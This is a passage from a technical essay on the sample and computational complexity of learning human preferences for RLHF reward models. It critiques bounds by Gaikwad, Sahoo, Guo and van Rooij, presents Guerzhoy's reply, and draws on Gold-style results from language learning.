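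The 2.5 billion figure also depends heavily on the choice of hypothesis class. Developers often fine-tune a network by training a small add-on called a low-rank adapter and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) counts 8.4 million adapter parameters for a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. A developer could go further and train only the reward model's final linear layer.

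| Candidate targets | Assumed VC dimension | Bound at 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Anything an 8-billion-parameter network can represent | 8 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Anything the adapter can reach | 8.4 million | 2.6 million |
| Linear rules on 4,096 frozen features | 4,096 | 1,280 |

The theorem holds in every row, but the assumption about where the target might lie differs. Someone who prefers the last row has to argue that human approval is close to linear in those features.

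Can an optimist cite the matching upper bounds instead? *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives the classical one. A learner that fits all its data succeeds once

$$m \ge \kappa_0\,\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

for some constant $\kappa_0$. With $d$ at 8 billion and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this comes to about 184 billion comparisons times the constant. The 2015 paper on optimal sample complexity removes the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so that the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants, but $d$ stays. Read in the other direction, a million comparisons guarantee an error of at most about $d/m = 8{,}000$, when no error can exceed 1.

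Counting only adapter parameters helps a little. Guo computes an upper bound on the prediction loss of an adapted language model, scaled so that a value of 1 or more is uninformative. For the 6.7-billion-parameter model, the bound is 0.918 with tokens as the examples and 1.148 with documents, so only the token count gives a guarantee, and it is weak. The bound also applies to predicting text, not preferences.

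Disagreement among annotators raises the number of examples needed. If 27 of every 100 annotators pick the other answer, no rule can predict individual choices with less than 27% error, so $\varepsilon$ has to mean the error in excess of the best rule. Devroye and Lugosi conclude that learning in this setting takes many more examples than the noise-free theory requires. The number grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ rather than $1/\varepsilon$, which adds another factor of ten at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), choosing the candidate with the fewest mistakes achieves the optimal rate here, so a cleverer general-purpose learner would gain at most a constant factor.

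### When every example is a good one

These numbers assume labelled data. With positive-only data, even a class of VC dimension 1 can be hopeless.

Suppose people disapprove of exactly one of a million possible responses, and a chatbot gives that response half the time and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. Each candidate target is "everything except response i", for some i. This class cannot shatter two responses, since no candidate excludes both. The learner needs about seven labelled examples to see the bad response with probability above 99%.

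If the learner sees only approved responses, at least 999,000 responses remain unseen after 1,000 examples, and any of these could be the bad one. If the learner approves the unseen responses, it is wrong about the bad one, which makes up half of the chatbot's output. If it rejects them, it is wrong about nearly all of the other half. Mixed strategies do no better on average, so the error stays close to 50%.

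Balas Natarajan showed in 1987 which classes can be learned from positive examples by a learner that must never approve anything bad. The class must have limited dimension, and it must always include a smallest candidate that contains every example seen so far. Intervals meet the second condition because the learner can guess the shortest interval that covers the approved lengths. The example with a million responses does not meet it, because "everything except 5" and "everything except 6" both contain the data and neither contains the other.

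François Denis argued in 1998 that PAC learning from positive examples needs extra information about the distribution, such as a supply of unlabelled items. In the example above, a few dozen unlabelled outputs would provide enough information, because one response would make up half of them but never appear among the approved ones.

In Valiant's 1984 model, the learner receives positive examples and can also ask whether an item of its choice belongs to the target. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) proves that the learner in this model still needs at least $(d-1)/9$ examples and queries. With $d$ at 8 billion, that is almost 900 million, so letting the learner choose its queries does not remove the dependence on $d$.

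These limits fit the first step of RLHF better than they fit reward modelling. In the first step, a language model learns from demonstrations that are all meant to be good, while every comparison used in reward modelling includes a rejected response.

### A lower bound written for human feedback

*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025), an unreviewed working paper, gives a bound for RLHF specifically. In its setup, prompts arrive at random, and a fraction $\alpha$ of them are hard. There are two possible worlds, $+$ and $-$. The true reward on easy prompts is the same in both, but the best answer to hard prompts differs. On a hard prompt, annotators favour the truly better answer with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ in world $+$ and $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$ in world $-$. Here $\varepsilon$ measures the annotators' bias, not the learner's error. On easy prompts, the labels are coin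 flips. The learner can see each prompt before deciding whether to use one of its $n$ comparisons on it.

Let $\gamma$ be the average true reward at stake on the hard prompts. Gaikwad's theorem is that every learner loses, in at least one of the two worlds, at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{4}\, e^{-n\alpha\kappa(\varepsilon)}, \qquad \kappa(\varepsilon) = 4\varepsilon\,\mathrm{atanh}(2\varepsilon).$$

The expected number of comparisons on hard prompts is at most $n\alpha$. The quantity $\kappa$ measures how much each of these comparisons helps distinguish the worlds, and equals the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ and one that does so with probability $\tfrac12-\varepsilon$.

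With $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\kappa$ is about 0.081. The factor multiplying $\gamma$ is then 0.11 at 1,000 comparisons, which is a real loss, but below 0.0001 at 10,000. The gap in the formula nearly disappears with a modest dataset, contrary to the paper's subtitle, "Why the Gap Always Wins".

That isn't the end of it, because the formula does not seem to match the set-up. Consider a hard prompt with two possible answers, A and B:

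| | World $+$ | World $-$ |
|---|---|---|
| Truly better answer | A | B |
| Chance that the label favours the better answer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Chance that the label favours A | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The better answer and the bias both flip between the two worlds, and the changes cancel, so the learner sees A win 60% of the time in either world. The divergence between the worlds is then zero rather than $\kappa$, and no number of comparisons can distinguish them. If the rewards in the two worlds mirror each other, every learner loses at least $\gamma/2$ in one of them, however many comparisons it sees. The printed inequality is still true, but it is far too weak.

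Gaikwad's companion theorem has a more serious flaw. Gaikwad assumes an oracle that flags the hard prompts and claims that a majority vote on those prompts then identifies the world. For the values above, cutting the loss to a tenth of $\gamma$ would take about 11,500 queries. But the majority favours A in both worlds, so the vote cannot distinguish them. Gaikwad describes simulations that might have exposed this flaw but reports no results from them.

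One can repair the formula by letting labels favour the better answer with probability 0.6 in both worlds. The labels then favour A in one world and B in the other, and $\kappa$ is the right measure. But the annotators are now honest but noisy, so the theorem is no longer about misspecified feedback. A bound that vanishes with more data does not describe biased feedback, because bias is not a sample-size problem.

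If the result is read as a sample-size bound, one can reply that developers can collect more data, or that real prompts are easier than the worst ones. Neither reply works if it is read as non-identifiability, which requires no adversarial ordering of the data and persists even with infinitely many random comparisons. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much either, since $\gamma/2$ may be large. An optimist must instead argue that annotators are not systematically wrong on the hard prompts, or that something other than their choices can identify the correct reward. A pessimist must show that such prompts exist, which the mathematics assumes and which can only be established by checking annotators against a better judge.

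### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

Random errors are the easier case because more labels can still remedy them. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tests such errors by drawing preference labels from a Bradley-Terry model, so that 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from their noiseless versions. The scaling trend that the paper's theory predicts persists with a slightly looser fit, but its theorem for noisy labels guarantees the trend only at larger numbers of comparisons.

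That holds because the errors in the experiment have no direction beyond the one Bradley-Terry gives them. Suppose instead that annotators add a bonus $b$ to answers that sound confident:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big((r_1 + b_1) - (r_2 + b_2)\big).$$

Suppose a hesitant correct answer has true reward $r=1$ and no bonus, while a confident wrong answer has $r=0$ and a bonus $b=2$ from raters' bias. Raters choose the correct answer with probability $\sigma(-1)$, or about 27%. They would choose it equally often if they were unbiased and valued the confident answer more by exactly 1. Choices therefore determine the sum $r+b$ but not $r$ and $b$ separately.

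A perfect fit to unlimited data therefore describes the recorded choices. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that, under an independence condition, the fitted score of a response is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. This result does not establish whether the score matches what people would approve of on reflection.

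Would a more varied group of annotators help? Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, put the limits into one formula. A policy learns over $K$ rounds, and in each round $M$ sources compare its behaviour with a reference. Each source's choice probabilities may deviate from the ideal ones by a total of at most $\omega$ over all the rounds. In the worst case, the total regret of any learner is at least of order

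$$\max\{\sqrt{K/M},\; \omega\},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors, and they give an algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$. With 10,000 rounds, going from one source to 100 cuts the first term from 100 to 10. But if every source is off by 0.1 in every round, $\omega$ is 1,000, and hiring more of the same does nothing about it. The average loss per round then stays around 0.1 for ever, because a persistent bias makes $\omega$ grow in step with $K$. A bias that annotators outgrow would leave $\omega$ fixed, and its share of the average loss would shrink to zero.

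Ignoring the bias can increase regret much more than the bias itself does. Shi and colleagues construct a case where a learner that pools all labels as if they were unbiased has regret of order $\min\{\omega\sqrt{K}, K\}$ over $K$ rounds. For $\omega = 10$ and 10,000 rounds, this is 1,000, ignoring constant factors, while a learner that accounts for the bias and has many sources could get close to 10.

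### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo and colleagues make the most dramatic claim about cost. They argue that no RLHF system can be representative of a large population, robust to perturbations and computationally tractable all at once, and they call this the alignment trilemma. Representative means that the estimated value of the policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its average value across people. Robust means that the policy stays acceptable with probability at least $1-\delta$ under perturbations such as unusual inputs or corrupted data. They claim that achieving both takes a number of operations of order

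$$\frac{2^{d_{\text{context}}}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta},$$

up to a further factor, where $n$ is the size of the population and $d_{\text{context}}$ is the number of dimensions along which contexts vary. At 50 dimensions the numerator is about $10^{15}$.

The paper doesn't prove this, but it does give a related sample count, which is the number of possible perturbations times the number of people, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. This count is right if each person's view in each context is a separate fact that reveals nothing about any other. The argument is the same as in the proof of the VC bound, with contexts in place of the rare items. If contexts consist of 50 yes-or-no features, the class of all possible rules shatters all $2^{50}$ contexts, while the class of linear rules in those features has VC dimension 51. So the exponential count comes from assuming that no inductive bias could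 help.

It also comes from a switch from averages to worst cases. The definition of robustness concerns perturbations drawn at random, so a developer can test a policy with relatively few samples. If more than one perturbation in 1,000 caused a failure, 4,600 random draws would include at least one failure with 99% probability, regardless of whether there are a million possible contexts or $2^{50}$. Finding a robust policy is a separate problem from testing one. But Sahoo and colleagues define the ideal objective as finding the best policy against the single worst perturbation, which is far harder. The population size $n$ is also in the denominator of their formula, so a larger population would make alignment easier, the reverse of what they want to show.

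They concede some of this, writing that their "complexity sketches rely on worst-case reasoning" and may overstate the difficulty in particular settings. Their complaint that annotators come mostly from a narrow slice of humanity is worrying even without an exponential bound, because annotators' shared views are a bias of the kind that $\omega$ measures, which causes problems at any sample size.

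### When Bradley-Terry is slightly wrong

Guo's thesis makes a claim that sounds nearly as bad about ranking $n$ fixed items, whose closest true scores differ by $\Delta$, from comparisons between randomly chosen pairs. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, about $n\log n/\Delta^2$ comparisons suffice. If their choice probabilities can deviate from the model by any amount $\gamma > 0$, and an adversary picks the deviations, Guo claims that about $n^2/\gamma^2$ are needed. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to Gaikwad's.) Guo estimates from published figures on annotator agreement that the real $\gamma$ is between 0.06 and 0.14, so practical preference learning would face the larger requirement.

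Strangely, the formula requires more comparisons as the model gets better. For 100 items, ignoring constants, it would require a million comparisons at a deviation of 0.1 and ten billion at a deviation of 0.001. With no deviation and a gap of 0.05, the number falls to about 184,000.

A simple argument rules out such a jump for any fixed list of items. If each label has at most a chance $\gamma$ of differing from its value under the exact model, then $N$ labels have at most a chance $N\gamma$ of including any difference. At $\gamma = 10^{-8}$, a dataset of 184,000 comparisons would almost certainly be the same as under the exact model, so any method that worked before would still work. The printed proof leads to the same conclusion. It allows information of order $\Delta^2/\gamma^2$ per useful comparison and counts a fraction $4/n$ of comparisons as useful, so the number of comparisons required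 is of order $n^2\gamma^2/\Delta^2$, which goes to zero as $\gamma$ does.

Guo acknowledges that the jump is a result about limits and that no experiment at a positive $\gamma$ can confirm it. But in the simulations, the number of comparisons needed for 100 items rises from 1,847 to 15,329 as $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 0.01.

At realistic values the adversary can prevent the learner from recovering the true order, not just slow it down. With a gap of 0.05, the better of two neighbouring items wins only 51.2% of the time. If $\gamma$ is 0.08 and the adversary controls that share of the choice probability, as in Guo's proof, it can choose deviations that make both possible orders of the pair produce exactly the same choice probabilities, including against every other item. The true order is then non-identifiable, as in the earlier sample-size bounds, so no number of comparisons is enough, including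 $n^2$.

The set-up also differs from a reward model in that each item has its own separate score, whereas a reward model shares its parameters across all responses. Guo notes that a learner that knows $\gamma$ and chooses its pairs well can bring the number of comparisons back to order $n\log n$.

Even without an adversary, a reward model can do harm when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) studies preferences that no difference of scores can represent. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.) The textbook case is a cycle in which 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. Score differences around a loop must add up to zero, so no scores can make all three positive. The best symmetric fit gives all three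 answers the same score and predicts 50% each time, which is ten percentage points too low. One could estimate the 60% rates quite accurately from the data, but the reward model cannot represent them.

### The exponential that a new algorithm removed

In online RLHF, annotators keep comparing new responses as training proceeds. By 2024, every known guarantee for this method required a number of samples exponential in $R_{\max}$, the range of the true reward. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, report that Xie and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that this exponential dependence might be unavoidable.

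The exponential comes from the flat end of the sigmoid. Suppose a good answer has a reward 10 above a bad one, and an excellent answer has a reward 11 above the bad one. In 20,000 comparisons with the bad answer, the good answer should lose about once on average and the excellent one about 0.33 times, so the results barely distinguish them. In direct comparisons between the two, the excellent answer wins 73% of the time, and a majority of 21 comparisons would correctly identify it as better about 99% of the time. The exponential arises when a learner keeps comparing its responses with those of a much weaker policy.

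Chen and colleagues therefore let the opponent improve. Their algorithm trains a policy against a fixed opponent, makes the result the new opponent, and repeats this about $R_{\max}$ times. Even a poor opponent allows some progress, and after enough rounds the opponent is close enough to the best policy for comparisons to be informative. The number of samples is of order

$$\frac{d\,R_{\max}^7 \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},$$

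where $d$ now counts the features in a linear model of preferences, $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, and $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward. The proof assumes that the true reward belongs to $\mathcal{R}$.

The practical gain is smaller than it sounds. Ignoring other factors, $R_{\max}^7$ is larger than $e^{R_{\max}}$ until $R_{\max}$ reaches about 21, where the worse answer would win roughly once in a billion comparisons. In the paper's main experiment, the new algorithm's final win rate was 73.3%, against 73.0% and 72.4% for two earlier methods. The result still matters to the dispute about worst cases, because nobody had proved that every learner needs exponentially many comparisons. The known algorithms needed that many because of how they chose their comparisons, and people mistook a weakness of those algorithms for a feature of the problem.

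Favourable theorems can also contain large constants. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that choosing the policy that is best under the current estimates requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ samples when learning from a fixed dataset, if the data cover the best policy. They measure success by the reward minus the KL penalty, which keeps the best policy's probability for every response within a factor $e^{\eta}$ of the reference model's, where $\eta = 1/\beta$. Their regret bound for the online setting contains the same factor, which is about 22,000 when rewards are between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$.

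Both papers also assume that the truth is among the candidates, and both bounds grow with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If the candidates are all the settings of 8 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the natural logarithm is about 89 billion.

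## From a hard worst case to one particular target

The bounds so far concern how many examples a learner needs. A learner also needs computing time, and can run out of it even with more than enough data. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove from limits on computing time that no feasible method can learn human-like behaviour from data. Choosing the better of two chatbot responses is human behaviour, so the claim seems to cover reward models too.

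### The theorem

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. The engineer can draw as many examples as time allows, each pairing a situation $s$ with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. A situation is a string of $n$ bits. For each situation, $B_s$ is the set of behaviours people might show, out of a larger set $B$ of possible behaviours. The engineer must find a program $A$, no longer than a given limit $K$, such that

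$$\Pr_{s}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n).$$

The fraction is the success rate of a random guess. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be small, provided it does not shrink faster than every power of $1/n$. If one behaviour in four is human-like, an accuracy of 26% might be enough. The engineer may fail on most attempts, as long as the chance of success is not negligible. This requirement is much weaker than exact identification or PAC learning.

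Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is intractable, meaning that no method can solve it in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of $n$. The theorem depends on the standard but unproven assumption that NP-hard problems, a large family of difficult search and decision problems, have no efficient solution, even for a computer that can make random choices.

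The proof is a reduction, which means that it turns a solution of one problem into a solution of another. The other problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples $(x, y)$, where $x$ has $n$ bits and $y$ has one, along with a size $k$ and a promise that one of two cases holds:

- Some efficient program of size at most $k$ predicts $y$ from $x$ perfectly.
- No program of size at most $k$, fast or slow, is right with probability above $\tfrac12 + 2^{-n^{c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

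With $c = \tfrac12$ and $n = 10{,}000$, the margin in the second case is $2^{-100}$, which is chance for all practical purposes. The two cases could hardly be further apart, yet Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. Now suppose that somebody had an efficient learner for AI-by-Learning:

1. Give the learner the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance and set $K = k$.
2. Test the program it returns on fresh examples.
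3. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
4. If that program beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the first case a good program exists, so the learner will eventually return one that does better than a coin flip. In the second case no program of that size does better than a coin flip. If the learner's program were right 51% of the time, testing it on 100,000 fresh examples would separate it from chance by six standard errors. An efficient learner could therefore be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which contradicts Hirahara's result.

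So for every efficient learner, there is some distribution that a short, fast program predicts perfectly but on which the learner does not reliably beat chance.

Setting $K = k$ also limits the reduction, because it gives the learner no more space than the promised perfect program needs. If a developer allowed a network ten times larger, a program of size $10k$ might beat chance in the "chance" case, and step 4 would then give the wrong answer. So the reduction as stated covers only learners that must be as compact as their target, which developers of reward models do not normally require.

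### Guerzhoy's reply

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), which the same journal, Computational Brain & Behavior, later published. Guerzhoy's main objection is that $\mathcal{D}$ means the distribution of situations and human behaviours in the informal argument, but any distribution that an efficient program can sample from in the proof. Step 1 of the reduction gives the learner examples that may have nothing to do with people, and a learner built for human behaviour might well fail on them.

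Defining AI-by-Learning as success on every such distribution fixes the proof, and the original appendix does require a method that works "regardless of the distribution". But the name "AI-by-Learning" is then wrong, because the theorem is then that some efficiently computable functions are not efficiently learnable. Guerzhoy notes that this has been well known since Valiant's 1984 paper.

Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. If the situation is a chess position, people's moves mostly obey the rules of chess, which excludes almost every function from positions to strings of bits. A problem can be intractable in general but easy in a particular case, so showing that a case is hard requires examining that case. Guerzhoy draws a comparison with SAT, the problem of setting yes-or-no variables so that a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C" all hold. SAT is NP-complete, but if no condition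 mentions more than two variables, a fast method always works.

The second objection is a reductio. The proof uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large set of labelled photographs, and prove that learning to classify the photographs is intractable, even though a neural network learned to do so in 2012.

Van Rooij and colleagues might answer that ImageNet pictures have a fixed size, while the theorem is about what happens as $n$ grows. That is a fair defence for ImageNet, but it doesn't cover the reply's other example, learning to tell pictures with an average brightness above 128 (on a scale from 0 to 255) from darker ones. This is easy for pictures of any size, yet the proof would imply that it is intractable as well. The defence would also exempt chatbots from the theorem, since they have a maximum input length too.

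Third, Guerzhoy points to inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no learner is better than another on an arbitrary problem, but a particular function may suit a particular learner very well, as natural images suit convolutional networks. He rightly doesn't count this as an error in the proof, since the theorem covers every efficient learner, whatever its bias. His objection applies to inferring that human behaviour is hard to learn because the whole class is, since a bias that cannot help on every distribution may still help on this one.

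This also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the real difficulty. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that real engineers have noisy data and a higher standard to meet, so their problem must be harder than Dr. Ingenia's. But Dr. Ingenia, unlike real engineers, has to handle any efficiently sampleable distribution. The idealised problem is easier in some respects and harder in another, so it could be easier or harder overall.

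### The defence, and a further argument from physics

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct answer, and *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the original conclusion as established. The closest thing to a defence, which Guerzhoy finds in their paper and in a social media post by van Rooij, is that the proof allows only efficiently sampleable distributions. This restriction is real but weak, because a program that outputs meaningless strings can also be efficient.

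The 2024 paper anticipates the objection that today's systems seem to work. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such systems look human-like only in lenient tests and are "wrong in exponentially many situations". That may be true, but a system can be wrong in that many situations and still succeed by their own definition. There are $2^{1000}$ situations of 1,000 bits, so a system that is right on 99% of them is wrong on about $10^{299}$, yet it easily meets the theorem's accuracy requirement. A stricter test that looks for failures is useful, but it draws situations from a different source, while the theorem defines accuracy on random draws from $\mathcal{D}$.

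They also argue that the result extends to parts of cognition, such as language or reasoning, because if all the parts could be modeled and combined efficiently, the whole would be tractable, and their theorem rules that out. Even if one grants the theorem, this shows only that at least one part, or combining them, is hard, not which. Predicting which of two replies to a letter a person would rather receive could be fairly easy, even if predicting everything she might write in reply to one is hopeless.

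Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds an argument from physics. Physical processes on Earth produced people who speak, so if no physical process can produce human-level language efficiently, either an exponentially unlikely event happened here or P ≠ NP is false. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He concludes that sceptics who assume P ≠ NP may be begging the question.

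This argument is weaker than it seems because evolution did not have to match a target. It produced creatures that speak, and whatever they said became human language. A learner has to recover one particular rule from its outputs, which can be much harder than making up a rule. For example, a computer can choose a secret key and encrypt a message in a fraction of a second, but the key may still be impossible to recover from the encrypted text.

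### The same argument about reward models

The theorem translates fairly directly, since Perfect-vs-Chance already has one-bit answers.

| In the theorem | For a reward model |
|---|---|
| Situation | A prompt with two responses |
| Behaviour | Which response the annotator picks |
| Distribution $\mathcal{D}$ | The source of prompts, responses and picks |
| Size limit $K$ | The space for the network's weights |
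| Chance level | 50% |

The argument would then run as follows:

1. No efficient learner beats chance on every source of picks that some short, fast rule predicts perfectly.
2. Some short, fast rule predicts people's picks.
3. So no efficient learner beats chance on people's picks.

The first premise still holds for reward models. Because a reward model assigns each response a score, it excludes cyclic preferences, which makes the class smaller but still hard to learn. Suppose the second response is always "I don't know", with a score of 0, and the first response scores 1 if a hidden rule accepts it and −1 if not. The first response is then picked exactly when the hidden rule accepts it, and the rule can be any function in Perfect-vs-Chance.

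The second premise favors reward models, because people disagree and no rule predicts every choice. We can still accept it for the sake of argument, since disagreement would not make learning easier.

The conclusion does not follow without a further premise, that people's choices are among the sources on which efficient learners fail, and nobody has argued for that. Held-out comparisons can also provide direct evidence against the conclusion. For example, a reward model that gets 5,500 of 10,000 comparisons right is ten standard errors above chance on that source.

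### What would repair the argument

Guerzhoy thinks a repair is conceivable in one of two ways. The first would require a mathematical description of human behaviour, since nobody can prove a theorem about an undefined distribution. The second would be to show that the data contain a subset that is as hard as a known hard problem and is of interest in itself.

For reward models, the description would have to cover a range of possible preferences, because a single fixed target is never hard in the formal sense. As in the example of the even-length strings, a learner that ignores its data and always outputs that target succeeds at once. A repaired theorem would therefore have to show, roughly, that no efficient learner can handle all the preferences that people might have, given what we know about them.

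The second route, a reduction, would write instances of a hard problem as prompts with two responses, so that people's choices between the responses reveal the solution. These prompts must also make up a reasonable share of the data. If they are one in 1,000, a reward model that does no better than chance on them loses at most 0.05 percentage points of overall accuracy compared with one that predicts them all.

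A task that is hard for the policy does not necessarily give the reward model a hard rule to learn. Suppose that people approve of a response to "prove this theorem" only if the proof is valid. The policy has to find a proof, which can be extremely hard, but the reward model only has to judge the proof in the response. If that proof is in a formal language, a program can check it quickly, and the developer can simply run the program. Even a reward model without access to the program may have seen the code of a proof checker in its training text, and Guerzhoy suggests that learning is very likely tractable when the code for the rule is in the data.

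If the response only claims that the theorem is true, without a proof, annotators cannot check it either. They may judge it by how confident it sounds, and may do the same when they only skim a long informal proof that contains a mistake. The resulting bias is in the labels, so more computing power would not fix it.

Cryptography supplies a hard case. Suppose a bank attaches a 128-bit code to each message, computed from the message and a secret 256-bit key. Each prompt is a message, and the two responses are its genuine code and a random one. Bank staff who hold the key always pick the genuine code. A short program containing the key predicts every pick. Three comparisons contain enough information to identify the key, because each genuine code is consistent with only about one wrong key in $2^{128}$. But if the scheme is secure, no efficient learner can find the key or do noticeably better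 than chance on new messages, however many picks it sees and however large its network.

So the class of all efficiently computable preferences includes some that are hard to learn, even for learners allowed much more space than the rule they are learning. But these are difficult to see as human preferences. The staff recognize genuine codes by using a secret key that the learner lacks, not because they like them better. A developer who wants correct scores would give the reward model access to the key or to somebody who holds it. Guerzhoy makes the same complaint about a one-time pad, a cipher whose key is as long as the message. Obviously nobody can learn to predict its output if the pad is kept out of the data, so the failure is uninteresting.

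The optimist's case is not conclusive, because someone might still find a natural family of preferences, such as those about the safety of computer code, in which experts rely on computations that leave no trace in the data. But nobody has yet shown that such a family makes up much of what annotators judge.

### Who has to prove what

Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved that human behaviour is learnable either. It may or may not be, and a failed hardness proof is not evidence that it is easy to learn.

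The theorem is also relevant in a more modest form. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, reported on a talk in which van Rooij described learning a model of human cognition as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". On this reading, and under the standard assumption about NP-hard problems, a guarantee that a method will learn people's preferences is valid only if it states some restriction on what those preferences might be.

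Simplicity alone is not a strong enough restriction. Suppose that people's picks follow a fast program of 1,000 bytes. There are $2^{8000}$ programs of that length, and a standard bound shows that about 55,000 comparisons are enough: with 99% probability, every one of these programs that fits all the comparisons is at least 90% accurate on new comparisons. Collecting that many is feasible, but no known method of finding a program that fits them is always much faster than trying an astronomical number of candidates. The favourable bounds of Chen and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues have the same limitation, since they apply to the number of samples and not to the computing time.

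Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who calls human-level AI inevitable must show that a tractable procedure for finding it exists and that they have it. That is reasonable if "inevitable" means guaranteed, but the same standard applies to their own claim. The lack of a proof that a procedure must succeed does not show that it cannot, so anyone who asserts impossibility has to show that the real target is a hard one.

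The burden of proof for a reward model depends on what people want from it. A company that wants to choose the better of two draft replies to customers can test the model on a few thousand fresh comparisons and use it if it does better than the current method. The company doesn't need a theory of why the model works, and a critic who cites the theorem would have to point to actual prompts on which the model fails.

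Testing on random prompts cannot assure a hospital that the reward model will never favour a dangerous dose. If the model makes no mistakes on 3,000 random prompts, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is below about 0.1%, but only for prompts from the same source. The test provides almost no evidence about a rare combination of drugs that did not come up. The developer would have to argue that the experts' rule for common cases also covers that combination, and that the network has learned that rule rather than a different one that gives the same answers on the 3,000 prompts.

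## Random data in place of adversarial data

Gold's adversary watches the learner and chooses what to show it next. People who compare chatbot responses usually haven't seen the reward model's guesses, so the obvious change is to assume the data are drawn at random instead of chosen by an adversary. Linguists and psychologists have debated this change for decades, because children appear to learn their first language from the kind of data that Gold proved insufficient.

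### Silence as evidence

Children hear many correct sentences but get little useful correction of their own mistakes, so their data are close to positive-only, yet they still learn what not to say. *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) gives the example of "I enjoy to sing", which is wrong even though "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing" are all fine. A child who assumed that "enjoy" works like "like" would never hear a sentence that contradicts the assumption. Vitányi and Chater reject some linguists' conclusion that such restrictions must be innate, arguing that no innate principle could plausibly cover a quirk of one English verb.

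Two years after Gold's paper, Horning (1969) avoided Gold's negative result in *A Study of Grammatical Inference* by studying grammars that attach a probability to each rule and so determine how often each sentence should occur. If the examples are drawn at random from the target grammar's distribution, a learner can recover the grammar from positive-only data. This result uses a slightly weaker definition of learning than Gold's and requires a strong assumption about which grammars are likely before the learner sees any data.

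When sentences are drawn at random, the absence of a sentence is evidence. Suppose one grammar predicts an "enjoy to" sentence once in every 1,000 sentences, and a rival grammar forbids them but is otherwise the same. After 10,000 sentences without a single "enjoy to", the evidence favours the rival by a factor of about 22,000, since $0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.000045$. The learner now has strong evidence against the broader grammar, even though nobody has labelled any sentence as ungrammatical. Gold's learner cannot reason this way, because the adversary may withhold a sentence for an arbitrarily long time.

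Chater and Vitányi extended the idea in 2007 to an ideal learner that always finds the shortest description of everything it has heard. No program can find shortest descriptions in general, so their 2017 paper replaces this learner with one that a computer can run. Given independent draws from a distribution in a suitably restricted class, the new learner settles with probability 1 on that exact distribution.

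A learner can settle on an exact probability even when the data, such as coin flips, never stop fluctuating. Suppose the possible chances of heads form a list that begins 1/2, 1/3, 3/4. After $n$ flips, the learner guesses the first entry within $n^{-1/3}$ of the observed share of heads. Once $n$ exceeds 512, this tolerance is below 1/8, so a share within the tolerance of 3/4 cannot also be within it of 1/2 or 1/3. If the true chance is 3/4, a standard bound shows that, with probability above 99.99%, the share stays within the tolerance of 3/4 for every $n$ above 512, so the learner keeps guessing 3/4.

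### Angluin's two results

Horning's result assumes both that the draws are random and that the learner knows something about their probabilities. Dana Angluin separated these assumptions in a 1988 report, which Heinz (2010) summarises in *Computational Theories of Learning and Developmental Psycholinguistics*.

In Angluin's first setting, somebody picks a target $K$ and any distribution that gives positive probability to every member of $K$ and to nothing else. The learner sees independent draws but knows nothing about the distribution. With probability 1, every member of $K$ eventually appears, so an endless run of draws is a text in Gold's sense, and a learner that succeeds on every text also succeeds here. Angluin showed that random examples give "no greater power than the ability to flip coins". If the learner must succeed with probability above 2/3, the identifiable classes are exactly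 those that Gold's learner could already identify. For any other class, and any learner, some distribution leaves the learner with at least a 1/3 chance of never settling on a correct answer.

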